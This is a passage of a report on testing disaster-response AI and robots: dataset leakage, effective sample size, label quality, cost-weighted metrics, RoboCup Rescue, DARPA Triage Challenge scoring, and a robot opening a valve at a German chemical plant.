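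Splitting images by event name can still put the same disaster in both the training and test data. Gerard and colleagues found that xBD's "Socal fire" and "Woolsey fire" are the same fire. Shibli and colleagues count 19 events in xView2, which includes both names, so when they held out one of these fires, the other was probably in the training data. Cutting maps into tiles causes a similar problem. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection in which tile edges divided 74,128 views of buildings into 153,178 pieces. If the tiles were split at random, a model could train on one half of a house and be tested on the other half.

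### Why thousands of images may be little evidence

CLARKE's developers tested their first models on 4,092 buildings, but these came from only four disasters. As shown earlier, errors within one disaster can occur together, which makes the number of errors vary more. Statisticians call the factor by which the variance grows the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of buildings per disaster and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two buildings in the same disaster. The number of buildings divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent buildings that would provide as much information.

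m is 4,092/4 = 1,023. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 1,022 × 0.05, or about 52, and the effective sample size is about 79. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for a model with 80% accuracy.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,092 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.01 | 11 | 365 | ±4 points |
| 0.05 | 52 | 79 | ±9 points |
| 0.20 | 205 | 20 | ±18 points |

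The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption, and the true correlation may differ between models. Labelling more buildings from the same four disasters would hardly help, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of disasters divided by ρ, which is 4/0.05 = 80. Spreading the same number of buildings across eight disasters would nearly double the effective sample, to 154.

An assessor who doesn't want to assume a correlation can treat each disaster's score as one observation. Dietrich and colleagues published separate scores for their best model on five unseen disasters:

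| Disaster | Combined F1 |
|---|---|
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.747 |
| Guatemala volcano | 0.721 |
| Nepal flooding | 0.616 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 0.403 |
| Sunda tsunami | 0.336 |

The overall score was 0.710, but it pools all the pixels, so disasters with more pixels count for more. The unweighted average of the five disasters' scores is 0.56. With so few disasters, the 95% confidence interval for that average is wide, from about 0.33 to 0.80, and it assumes that the five are a fair sample of future disasters.

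### Whose labels are right?

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 public damage datasets and found that all of them took their labels from people viewing overhead images, never from inspectors on the ground. It then compared drone-image and satellite-image labels for the same 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Both sets of labels used the Joint Damage Scale, and the people labelling the satellite images did not see the drone images.

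Each building appeared in about two satellite images on average, so the disagreement depends on which one is used:

- 29% if the comparison uses a satellite image that agrees with the drone label whenever there is one
- 32% if it uses the satellite image closest in time to the drone image
- 36% if it uses one that disagrees whenever possible

People usually saw less damage in the satellite images than in the drone images. The drone images received more than twice as many "major damage" labels. Buildings labeled "minor damage" in the drone images were more often labeled "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite images. The numbers of buildings labeled as destroyed differed by less than 5%.

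A model that reproduced every satellite label would therefore still disagree with the drone labels for at least 29% of these buildings. A model that scores better against satellite labels may not produce a map any closer to the buildings' actual condition. But Manzini and colleagues go too far when they argue that this disagreement makes even a 10% improvement on such labels questionable, because a model can still get better at recognising what a satellite image shows.

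The 29% is uncertain. Ian accounts for 90% of the buildings, and when group sizes are this unequal, m in the design effect is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of buildings. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample is only about 24 buildings. The study's very small p-values are based on treating every building as independent.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the people who labelled the images. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini and colleagues report that after a single reviewer had approved or corrected the labels, a committee changed 7% of those for drone images, 14% for images from crewed aircraft and 21% for satellite images. Most of the changes were to labels that the reviewer had left alone. The committee's labels may also be wrong, but these figures show that one reviewer per image isn't enough for a reliable test set.

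When two satellite images showed the same building, their labels disagreed only 7.4% of the time. But a committee had reviewed all the satellite images of each building together, which would have made their labels more consistent, so human inconsistency could still be a major cause of the 29%.

Ground inspections would provide better evidence, but inspectors use different scales, with no agreed conversion to the Joint Damage Scale. When researchers compared the Rolling Fork tornado map with Red Cross surveys, average precision was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how they converted the inspectors' grades into "damaged" and "undamaged".

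Relying on images alone can cause harm. After Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of ground inspections. According to a National Academies report cited by Manzini and colleagues, people mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

### Choosing metrics that fit the job

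A single score can rank the wrong model first. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are destroyed, and missing a destroyed building is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed buildings missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 91.5% |
| F1 for destroyed buildings | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 410 | 180 |

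Model A has the better accuracy and F1, but Model B does less than half as much harm. The total cost is

false alarms × C + misses × M,

where C and M are the costs of one false alarm and one miss. Model B finds 15 more destroyed buildings at the price of 70 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss costs more than 70/15, or about 4.7, false alarms. Agencies that can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it is above 4.7.

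Reporting more scores doesn't always add information. Cioppa and colleagues point out that F1 and intersection over union (IoU) always rank models in the same order, since IoU = F1/(2 − F1). The rankings can differ once researchers average IoU over several classes. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive, so a report should name that class.

Results for each disaster matter because a good average can hide poor performance on one of them. In the BRIGHT Challenge, the winner was the only ranked team to score above 0.1 on the California wildfire. The other leading teams did reasonably well only on the hurricane. An assessor should report the lowest score for any disaster and the number of buildings behind it, since a score based on only a few buildings means very little. In CLARKE's dataset, Manzini and colleagues count 14,326 buildings for Hurricane Ian and four for the Champlain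 Towers collapse.

The same applies to groups within a disaster. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) examines models that rate a building's damage partly from the buildings around it. One test scene is the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, where 75 of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings stood among intact ones. A model that relies on the surrounding buildings could miss many of these 75 and still find most of the rest, so the 75 need a separate recall score.

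Calibration also needs to be checked separately for each disaster. Suppose a model labels 100 buildings in each of two disasters, all with 80% confidence, and gets 95 right in the first and 65 in the second. It looks perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time overall, but its confidence is too low in the first disaster and too high in the second.

Most offline tests don't measure data-to-decision time because the images are already on the computer, so they would not include delays like the day-long wait for images when CLARKE was used in Florida. A developer can include some of this delay by sending the original files over a deliberately slow connection and measuring the time from the start of the transfer until a person has checked the results. This still leaves out delays caused by other urgent work at the scene.

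### What practitioners asked about

Manzini and colleagues report that practitioners on CLARKE's training course asked only one question about its evaluation results. They cared mainly about whether its output would fit their existing workflows and their organisations' formats. The developers concluded that the field needs new metrics, because practitioners wanted faster and better decisions.

The course had already covered the direction of the model's errors, and participants may have trusted the developers to check the rest, so their lack of questions doesn't show that they thought accuracy was unimportant.

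The survey after the course provides even less evidence. Nine of the 21 respondents expected to use CLARKE, but the other 70 participants didn't reply, so the share of all participants who expected to use it could have been anywhere from 10% to 87%. People who liked the system may have been more likely to reply, and those who expected to use it may not have done so.

Developers can still test what practitioners asked about by giving a responder the model's spreadsheet from a past disaster, asking which address a crew should visit first, and recording how long the answer takes and whether it is right. This would reveal problems that an F1 score cannot, such as a confusing column or a missing street address.

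### Simulated disasters

A simulator provides exact labels, since its designers know where they placed every casualty and which walls they broke. They can also show the same street with and without smoke, or repeat a rare collapse many times. Adding artificial fog or blur to real photographs provides some of the same control, although the original labels may still be wrong.

There is little evidence that good results in simulation predict good results in the field. Fixes for synthetic corruption brought little or no consistent gain on real photographs. The tests of rebuilt colour images and of robot planners in fires took place only in simulation, so they can't show whether their rankings would hold in the field.

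To find out, researchers would need to test several systems both in simulation and on real data, then compare the rankings. With n systems and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Suppose systems A, B, C and D come first to fourth in simulation, but the order on real data is B, A, D, C. Every d is 1 or −1, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The simulation separated the better pair from the worse pair but picked the wrong winner. Four systems are also too few for a firm conclusion, because even a random order would match perfectly once in 24 times.

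Until such comparisons exist, simulation is more useful for finding faults than for approving a system. A detector that finds every casualty in simulated dust may still fail in real dust. If it misses every casualty in the simulation, developers have a specific problem to investigate, although the flaw may be in the simulator.

### What benchmarks can and can't do

Benchmarks let researchers compare many methods under the same conditions, which is never possible in real disasters. In the BRIGHT Challenge, 46 teams worked on the same two unseen disasters. The two best teams independently decided to process the photograph and the radar image separately before combining them. In the second-placed team's own tests, this raised mAP from 0.120 to 0.264. Public data and code also let others check old results, as Gerard and colleagues did when they retrained the winning xView2 model on a fairer split.

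People who prepare test data often remove difficulties that responders would face. An alignment error of a few metres can be as large as a small house, but Chen and colleagues supplied the BRIGHT images already aligned. In İslahiye, the image taken after the earthquake was up to 5 metres out of place, and researchers shifted it before testing their models.

A popular score can also narrow research. Cioppa and colleagues describe how methods designed to maximise the same score tend to become alike. In one earthquake-mapping challenge, the results were so close that the organisers recognised the top four teams.

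Secrecy helps keep a test honest. Cioppa and colleagues distinguish tests by what the developer can see:

| Test | Developer has the images | Developer has the labels | User's trust in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | Yes | Yes | Very low |
| Challenge | Yes | No | Reasonable |
| Private test | No | No | Very high |

Even a private test loses value with use, because every published score reveals something about the hidden data. Secrecy also can't make up for bad labels or data from too few disasters. But a private test can expose models that do well only on familiar data. In a contest to detect illegal waste dumping, every method did acceptably on the test set, but none had a better F1 score than random guessing on the separate challenge set.

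### Checklist for an offline test

1. Write down the decision the model will support, the sensor it will use and how many false alarms one miss is worth.
2. Put whole disasters on one side of the split. Check dates and locations for the same event under two names.
3. Choose between versions of the model using a disaster that is in neither the training nor the test set.
4. Compare the model with a constant answer, the number of buildings alone and the image from before the disaster alone.
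5. State the number of disasters next to the number of buildings, and calculate the margin of error from the scores for each disaster.
6. Name the source of the labels. Have two people label a sample independently, and compare another sample with ground inspections.
7. Report misses, false alarms and calibration for each disaster and damage grade, including the worst disaster.
8. Run the test again with misaligned outlines and with images as coarse as the field team might send.
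9. Record whether the developers saw the test images, how long they had them and how many times they submitted results.
10. Time the whole process from the original files to an answer that a responder can use.

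## Testing in exercises and real deployments

Physical tests can show whether a robot will get up the stairs, lose its radio link or slow down the medics it is meant to help, which recorded images can't. These tests range from driving up a single ramp to working in a real emergency, and testers have less control over the conditions as the tests become more realistic.

| Test | What the testers control | What the test can't show |
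|---|---|---|
| Single-skill lane | The terrain, its dimensions and the task | Whether the skills work together at an unfamiliar site |
| Competition | The course, time limit and scoring, which are the same for every team | Whether a higher score means a better rescue |
| Full exercise | The casualties, their recorded condition and the hazards | The effects of real injuries and of hazards nobody planned |
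| Review of a deployment | Only what the team records | What would have happened without the system |

### Test lanes and RoboCup Rescue

A test lane isolates one skill, such as climbing stairs or opening a door, on a course that other groups can rebuild. A committee at the standards organisation ASTM International develops such tests for response robots. Its chair, Adam Jacoff, works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

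Many of the lanes at RoboCup Rescue, a yearly contest for university and other research teams, come from these methods. According to *RoboCupRescue Rules 2025F* (RoboCupRescue Robot League, 2025), the league began just before the World Trade Center collapse and aims to let responders do extremely hazardous work from a safer distance.

The 2026 contest had 23 teams and ten lanes. *SPARC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the lanes, which include gravel, rotating ramps, pipes and pallets, doors, stairs and a maze. Six of them share a floor area of 2.4 by 4.8 metres, and the organisers can tilt the middle of four lanes to make them harder. They can also narrow the path, but they guarantee a gap of at least 90 centimetres, so a robot could win and still be too big for the steel beams at the World Trade Center.

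Teams typically make four runs in each lane. The best teams then advance to a semi-final that joins selected lanes into longer sequences. This is much harder, because small failure rates compound. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time in each of ten lanes and its failures are independent, it will get through all ten in a row only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time.

Teams have traditionally built their own robots, so a win may reflect better wheels or motors more than better software. The league is therefore developing the Standard Platform for Autonomous Rescue Competition (SPARC), in which every team will use the Unitree A2-W. The robot weighs 52 kilograms and has four wheeled legs and two lidars. A team using one won RoboCup Rescue in 2026.

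The draft rules give more weight to autonomy than to remote control and require separate reporting of the two. Teams will have to publish their software after each world championship. Groups without the robot could develop software in simulation and then run it on machines that the organisers provide. If enough groups do this, the league could compare rankings in simulation with rankings on real robots, a comparison that simulated disaster tests have mostly lacked.

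SPARC won't control every variable, because teams can add their own computers and sensors. There is no standard arm yet, so the first contests will probably concentrate on navigation. The results will also apply to only one type of robot. Software tuned for the A2-W's wheels and lidars might need a lot of changes to work on a small tracked machine.

Wang and colleagues have also released sensor recordings from two 2026 competitions. For one competition, they separately scanned the arena with a hand-held 3D scanner, so researchers can check a robot's map against an independent record. Several of the tunnel experiments described earlier had no such record.

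### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot completes 20 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

A robot that fails one mission in seven would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 20 missions. The failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record is roughly 3 divided by the number of missions, which gives 15% here.

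| Runs, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A robot that fails half the time could still complete four runs in a RoboCup lane without a failure. At four runs a year, a team would need 75 championships without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its robot's failure rate in one lane is below 1%. After 20 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 14% if the robot never failed and 22% if it failed once.

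These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. Twenty runs on one course in dry weather provide little evidence of how a machine will perform in rain, as do thousands of buildings from one hurricane for how a system will perform in the next. Repeated runs with a single machine can't reveal a fault that occurs only when many machines operate at once, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

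Developers can learn more from a limited number of runs by recording how close each one came to failing. Twenty successful runs with plenty of battery left are more reassuring than 20 in which the robot nearly tipped over five times, although the pass rate is the same.

### The Triage Challenge in 2024 and 2025

DARPA's Triage Challenge is the most ambitious public test so far of robots that find and assess casualties. It ran for three years, with a competition in each. Pamplin, in *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a presentation by the doctor who manages the programme, sets out how the courses became harder:

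| | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties per course | 9–18 | 18–30 | Up to 50 |
| Visibility | Daylight | Darkness, smoke and dust | Large changes in light, smoke and dust |
| Hidden casualties | None | Some partly hidden | Some completely hidden |
| Casualties' movement and condition | Still, with no change | Some walking, some getting better or worse | Some getting better or worse |
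| Help with positioning | Markers on the course | None | Not stated |

In 2024, each team had three runs. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the results, and for all but one of the 11 teams, the final score equals the average of the two best runs. DART, a system from the research organisation Battelle, won with 92.5 after runs of 79, 61 and 106. Six teams scored zero in at least two runs. Leaving out the worst run hides unreliability that a rescue service would want to know about, though it is reasonable in a contest, where a loose cable can ruin a run.

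The 2025 rules awarded up to 25 points for each casualty, before bonuses for speed. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams earned 5 points for a correct location. For severe bleeding and breathing difficulty, they gained 4 points for each correct report and lost 2 for each wrong one. They could also gain or lose 1 point for the condition of each of four body regions and 2 points for each of three signs of alertness. Correct heart and breathing rates earned 1 point each, with no penalty for errors.

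These rules encouraged guessing. If q is the chance of being right about severe bleeding, the expected score is

4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2,

which is positive whenever q is above one-third. A detector no better than a coin toss, like those described earlier for severe bleeding, would gain an average of one point per casualty. For a medic, a robot that guesses may be worse than one that reports nothing, because a false "no bleeding" could send the medic to someone else.

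Each team made one run at a simulated crash of a C-130 transport aircraft and one at a night ambush.

| Team | Aircraft crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 (1st) | 192 (4th) | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 (2nd) | 247 (3rd) | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 (4th) | 279 (1st) | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 (3rd) | 162 (6th) | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 (6th) | 278 (2nd) | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 (5th) | 181 (5th) | 357 |
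| AIR TAGS | 33 (8th) | 110 (7th) | 143 |
| Robotika | 36 (7th) | 0 (joint last) | 36 |
| TTT | 0 (last) | 0 (joint last) | 0 |

DART won because of its lead in the crash scenario. It scored 64% less on the night course than in the crash scenario, and Coordinated Robotics, UAS-DTU and RoboScout all beat it there. The nine teams' combined score fell by only 22%, and UAS-DTU's more than doubled, so a lower number of available points can't fully explain DART's drop.

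The rank correlation between scores on the two courses is about 0.6 for all nine teams, but much of that comes from the weakest teams doing badly on both. Among the six teams with the highest totals, it is about −0.3. Six teams are too few to show that the correlation is really negative, and choosing them by their total pushes it down. Even so, an agency that had seen only the crash results would have had little idea which of the leading systems to use in the ambush.

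Darkness may explain DART's lower score, but the courses also differed in layout and casualties, and each team attempted each course only once. DARPA would have had to run the same course several times by day and by night to isolate the effect of darkness.

The total score also combines different abilities. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, received an award for finding the most casualties, although DART finished 98 points ahead overall. Someone choosing a system to search a large area might reasonably have preferred RoboScout.

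### How the 2026 final worked

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. It began with four separate tests, called gates, each scored from 0 to 100. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* explains the scoring:

| Gate | What the robots had to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Find casualties without human control within 15 minutes | Earlier finds earned more, and false alarms cost points |
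| Rapid triage | Make a first assessment of each casualty within 5 minutes | Earlier correct assessments earned more, and wrong ones cost points |
| Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation | Average accuracy on the three tasks |
| Accurate vitals | Measure heart rate and breathing rate from a distance | Share of correct measurements |

For rapid triage, DARPA gave the teams the casualties' positions in advance, so a robot with poor search software could still show how well it assessed people. Developers could also tell which part of their system needed work, which had been difficult with the single total scores used in 2025.

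The best teams went on to work with medics. The medics entered five minutes after the robots, having looked at the robots' reports on a digital map, and could interact with the robots as they worked. The score combined five measures. The table shows their weights and applies them to two invented teams, assuming that every measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Weight | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
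| Severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time | 20% | 60 | 90 |
| Fast, accurate location by the machines | 25% | 80 | 60 |
| Fast, accurate first triage by the machines | 25% | 70 | 55 |
| Correct priorities for evacuation | 15% | 60 | 70 |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first vehicles | 15% | 40 | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| Bonus for autonomy | | 15 | 0 |
| Final score | | 79.5 | 66.3 |

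Team A scores 0.20 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 64.5 before the bonus. It then gets the 15-point bonus because its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. Team B's operators took control too often to qualify.

If there were 20 severely injured casualties, Team A's medics treated 12 of them in time and Team B's treated 18. Team A still wins easily, because the bonus is worth as much as raising the share of casualties treated by 75 percentage points (0.20 × 75 = 15). The bonus has no partial credit, so a team at 59% autonomy gets none of it.

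These weights make some sense because DARPA wanted to develop sensing and software, and half the score depends on how well the machines locate and triage casualties. The number of people treated also depends on the medics, so giving it more weight could have rewarded a team for having a quicker medic. Autonomy has practical value too, because a robot that needs constant steering occupies a person who could be doing other work. But a rescue service that cares mainly about survival would need to see the treatment figure separately.

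### The result, and the missing comparison

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART won $500,000 for second place. According to Violante, the simulated tornado had struck an open-air market. Some of the 54 casualties were in collapsed buildings and basements, others were slumped in cars or lying on the ground, and some were walking around asking for help.

DARPA's list of winners shows that DART won the component tests for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout won only the fourth, for vital signs. DART still lost the full exercise. One final can't show that this would happen again, but the result is a good reason not to choose a system on component scores alone.

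DARPA's list shows the prizes but not the scores, so the size of RoboScout's lead is unclear. DARPA describes the grand prize as going to the team with the "most lives saved". In a simulation, that can only mean success under the scoring rules, which give treating casualties in time a weight of 20%.

The published results rank teams against one another but don't compare the robot-medic teams with medics working alone, so they can't show whether the robots improved the response. Battelle reported after the 2025 event that DART had earned "high praise from medics" who tested it. That praise is evidence that medics could work with the system, but it doesn't show that the system made them faster.

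A fair comparison would let medics working without robots start immediately. In the final, the robots entered five minutes before the medics. If the medics could have entered safely during those minutes, the robots would have to save more time than the medics lost by waiting. If the scene was still too dangerous to enter, the robots' reports would help without delaying the medics. DARPA's scenario assumes that there are too many casualties, or too difficult an environment, for responders to assess everyone quickly.

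Medics also can't do the same course twice, because they would remember where the casualties were. Organisers would need pairs of similar courses and would have to decide at random which one each crew did with robots. Suppose the robots raise the share of severely injured casualties treated in time by 10 percentage points, and the difference between a crew's two runs has a standard deviation of 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of crews needed is about

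(1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)² = 17.6,

or 18 crews and 36 runs. That is a lot for an event that set aside one day for its last round, but it is feasible for a research programme. If the robots' true benefit were only 5 points, the organisers would need about 71 crews.

DARPA's stated aims help explain why the contest had no such comparison. The *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) list the goals as inspiring new ways to detect injuries, widening the range of available systems and building a research community. A prize contest suits those goals. Pamplin's presentation goes further and equates time saved with lives saved. This is plausible for someone bleeding heavily, but a trial would have to show that medics reach such people sooner.

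### Actors, make-up and rehearsals

The organisers used actors and manikins with simulated injuries because nobody can schedule a real disaster or withhold care from its victims to test a robot. A major advantage over a real scene is that the correct answers are known. The actors wore chest straps that measured heart rate and breathing, and the organisers tracked everyone's location.

An actor's body doesn't match the simulated injury. Someone with make-up blood on their leg still has a healthy person's pulse, while someone losing a lot of blood often has a fast, weak pulse and cold, pale skin. A robot that combined these signs correctly could therefore do worse in the contest than one that only looked for red patches. Pamplin lists changes in the casualties' condition during the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, and the vital-signs gate included people at different levels of activity. Exercise can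 raise an actor's heart rate, but it doesn't reproduce blood loss. DARPA acknowledges in its rules that there are limits to what actors and manikins can simulate.

In all three years, the casualties were to respond to spoken prompts. This probably makes the contest easier than a real scene, where many people may be unable to reply.

Rehearsal can also inflate results. Before each competition, DARPA held a practice workshop on similar scenes. Photographs from the March 2025 workshop show robots on the "Night Ambush" and "C130 Crash" courses, half a year before the competition used scenarios with the same names. The organisers held these workshops so that teams could connect their robots to the scoring system and get data to develop their software.

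Self-funded teams had especially limited access to data. The rules barred them from collecting data on people for the contest except at DARPA's events, because DARPA couldn't supervise research by teams it had no contract with. DARPA suggested they use simulation instead. The restriction protected volunteers, but it also meant much of these teams' training data came from the same kind of staged casualties as the test.

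Moving the final to Texas made it a better test of transfer to a new location, because the earlier competitions and the March 2026 workshop had been held at a site in Georgia. The rules also guaranteed teams only general information about the setting, such as that a building had collapsed in an earthquake.

DARPA's 2025 contest excluded extreme temperatures, fire, tremors and hazardous materials, but other contests cover some of these. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) describes the 29-team final of China's national rescue-robot competition in October 2026, where a robot dog had to withstand about 140°C inside a container and others searched for trapped people through thick smoke.

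Responders can also try out equipment outside a contest. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a remote-controlled robot dog and a radio network whose units relay one another's signals. Such trials can reveal awkward controls or a radio that fails deep inside a building. But the announcement gives no measurements, so other agencies can't use it to decide whether the equipment is good enough.

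### A robot at a chemical plant

In November 2024, a fire broke out at a chemical plant in Germany. Two weeks later, staff found a highly explosive gas in a damaged reactor. To make the reactor safe, someone had to open a valve beside it and let in an inert gas, but turning the valve could set off an explosion. The plant stopped production and kept people about 200 metres away.

*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotics task force opened the valve. The team chose a commercial tracked robot because people could carry it up the narrow staircase, while the other available robots were too large and heavy.

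Before the mission, the operators practised on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach the valve only by propping itself up in a way that risked tipping over, so the plant's workshop made an arm extension with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could turn the lever even if the arm was slightly out of position. The team fixed the tool firmly to the gripper because dropping it on the reactor could have caused an explosion.

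On the day, the operators took about ten minutes to drive the robot a short distance to the valve, in poor light and around debris. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the video with them and helped them identify the right reactor and valve. The robot opened the valve, and a drone outside the building filmed a flow meter to confirm that the gas was flowing.

The robot did this without AI software. The researchers had built it a box of lidar, thermal cameras, depth cameras and computers, with software for mapping and exploration. They removed the box before the mission because it needed Wi-Fi, which they couldn't set up over 200 metres in time, and because it had no protection against corrosive vapour or water. As with the reduced map from Dekle Beach, limited communication made the software less useful.

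| Plan or assumption | What happened | A test that could have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The research sensors would help the operators | The team removed them because of the radio link and the corrosive air | A run at 200 metres, through steel-reinforced walls, with only the robot's own radio |
| An indoor drone would give a second view of the valve | The team aborted the flight because radio signals didn't penetrate the building | The same test with both machines at once |
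| The robot's seals could cope with the site | Chemicals damaged its seals and tracks | Exposure to the expected chemicals, followed by inspection |
| The operators could find the valve on video | They had help from someone who knew the plant | A search by operators who had never seen the building |

A test lane with stairs and a valve would have revealed none of these problems, but engineers can build most of them into a repeatable test once a deployment has exposed them. The review is most useful for choosing which conditions to include in the next test.

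The researchers argue that mapping, automatic driving to a chosen point and warnings about tipping would have helped. That is plausible, especially for the slow drive to the valve, but the mission didn't test it. A mapping system that worked well in a laboratory might have failed in the dark, wet building. The researchers also admit that research software can't guarantee reliable operation, which is a serious problem next to a reactor that a knock could detonate.

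Their evidence also has gaps. Without the sensor box, the only recording made for documentation came from a low-quality camera. When the team returned about a year later to photograph and scan the building, workers had already reinforced parts of the structure and removed several vessels and pipes. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest fitting cheap, disposable sensor units next time, which would store data on board even if the radio couldn't send it. They are also considering using pictures of burned objects from the site, such as a fire extinguisher and pliers, to test how well standard detectors recognise objects after a fire.

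The mission succeeded, and the researchers say it likely helped prevent significant damage, but nobody can know whether the reactor would otherwise have exploded. As the earlier table shows, one success is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Successful missions may be more likely to be published, so a collection of such reports could make robots look more reliable than they are. Agencies could avoid this by recording every request for a robot, including those where the team declined, the robot broke on the way or responders finished the job without it. Murphy's account of the World Trade Center did some of this by counting unused call-outs as well as searches.
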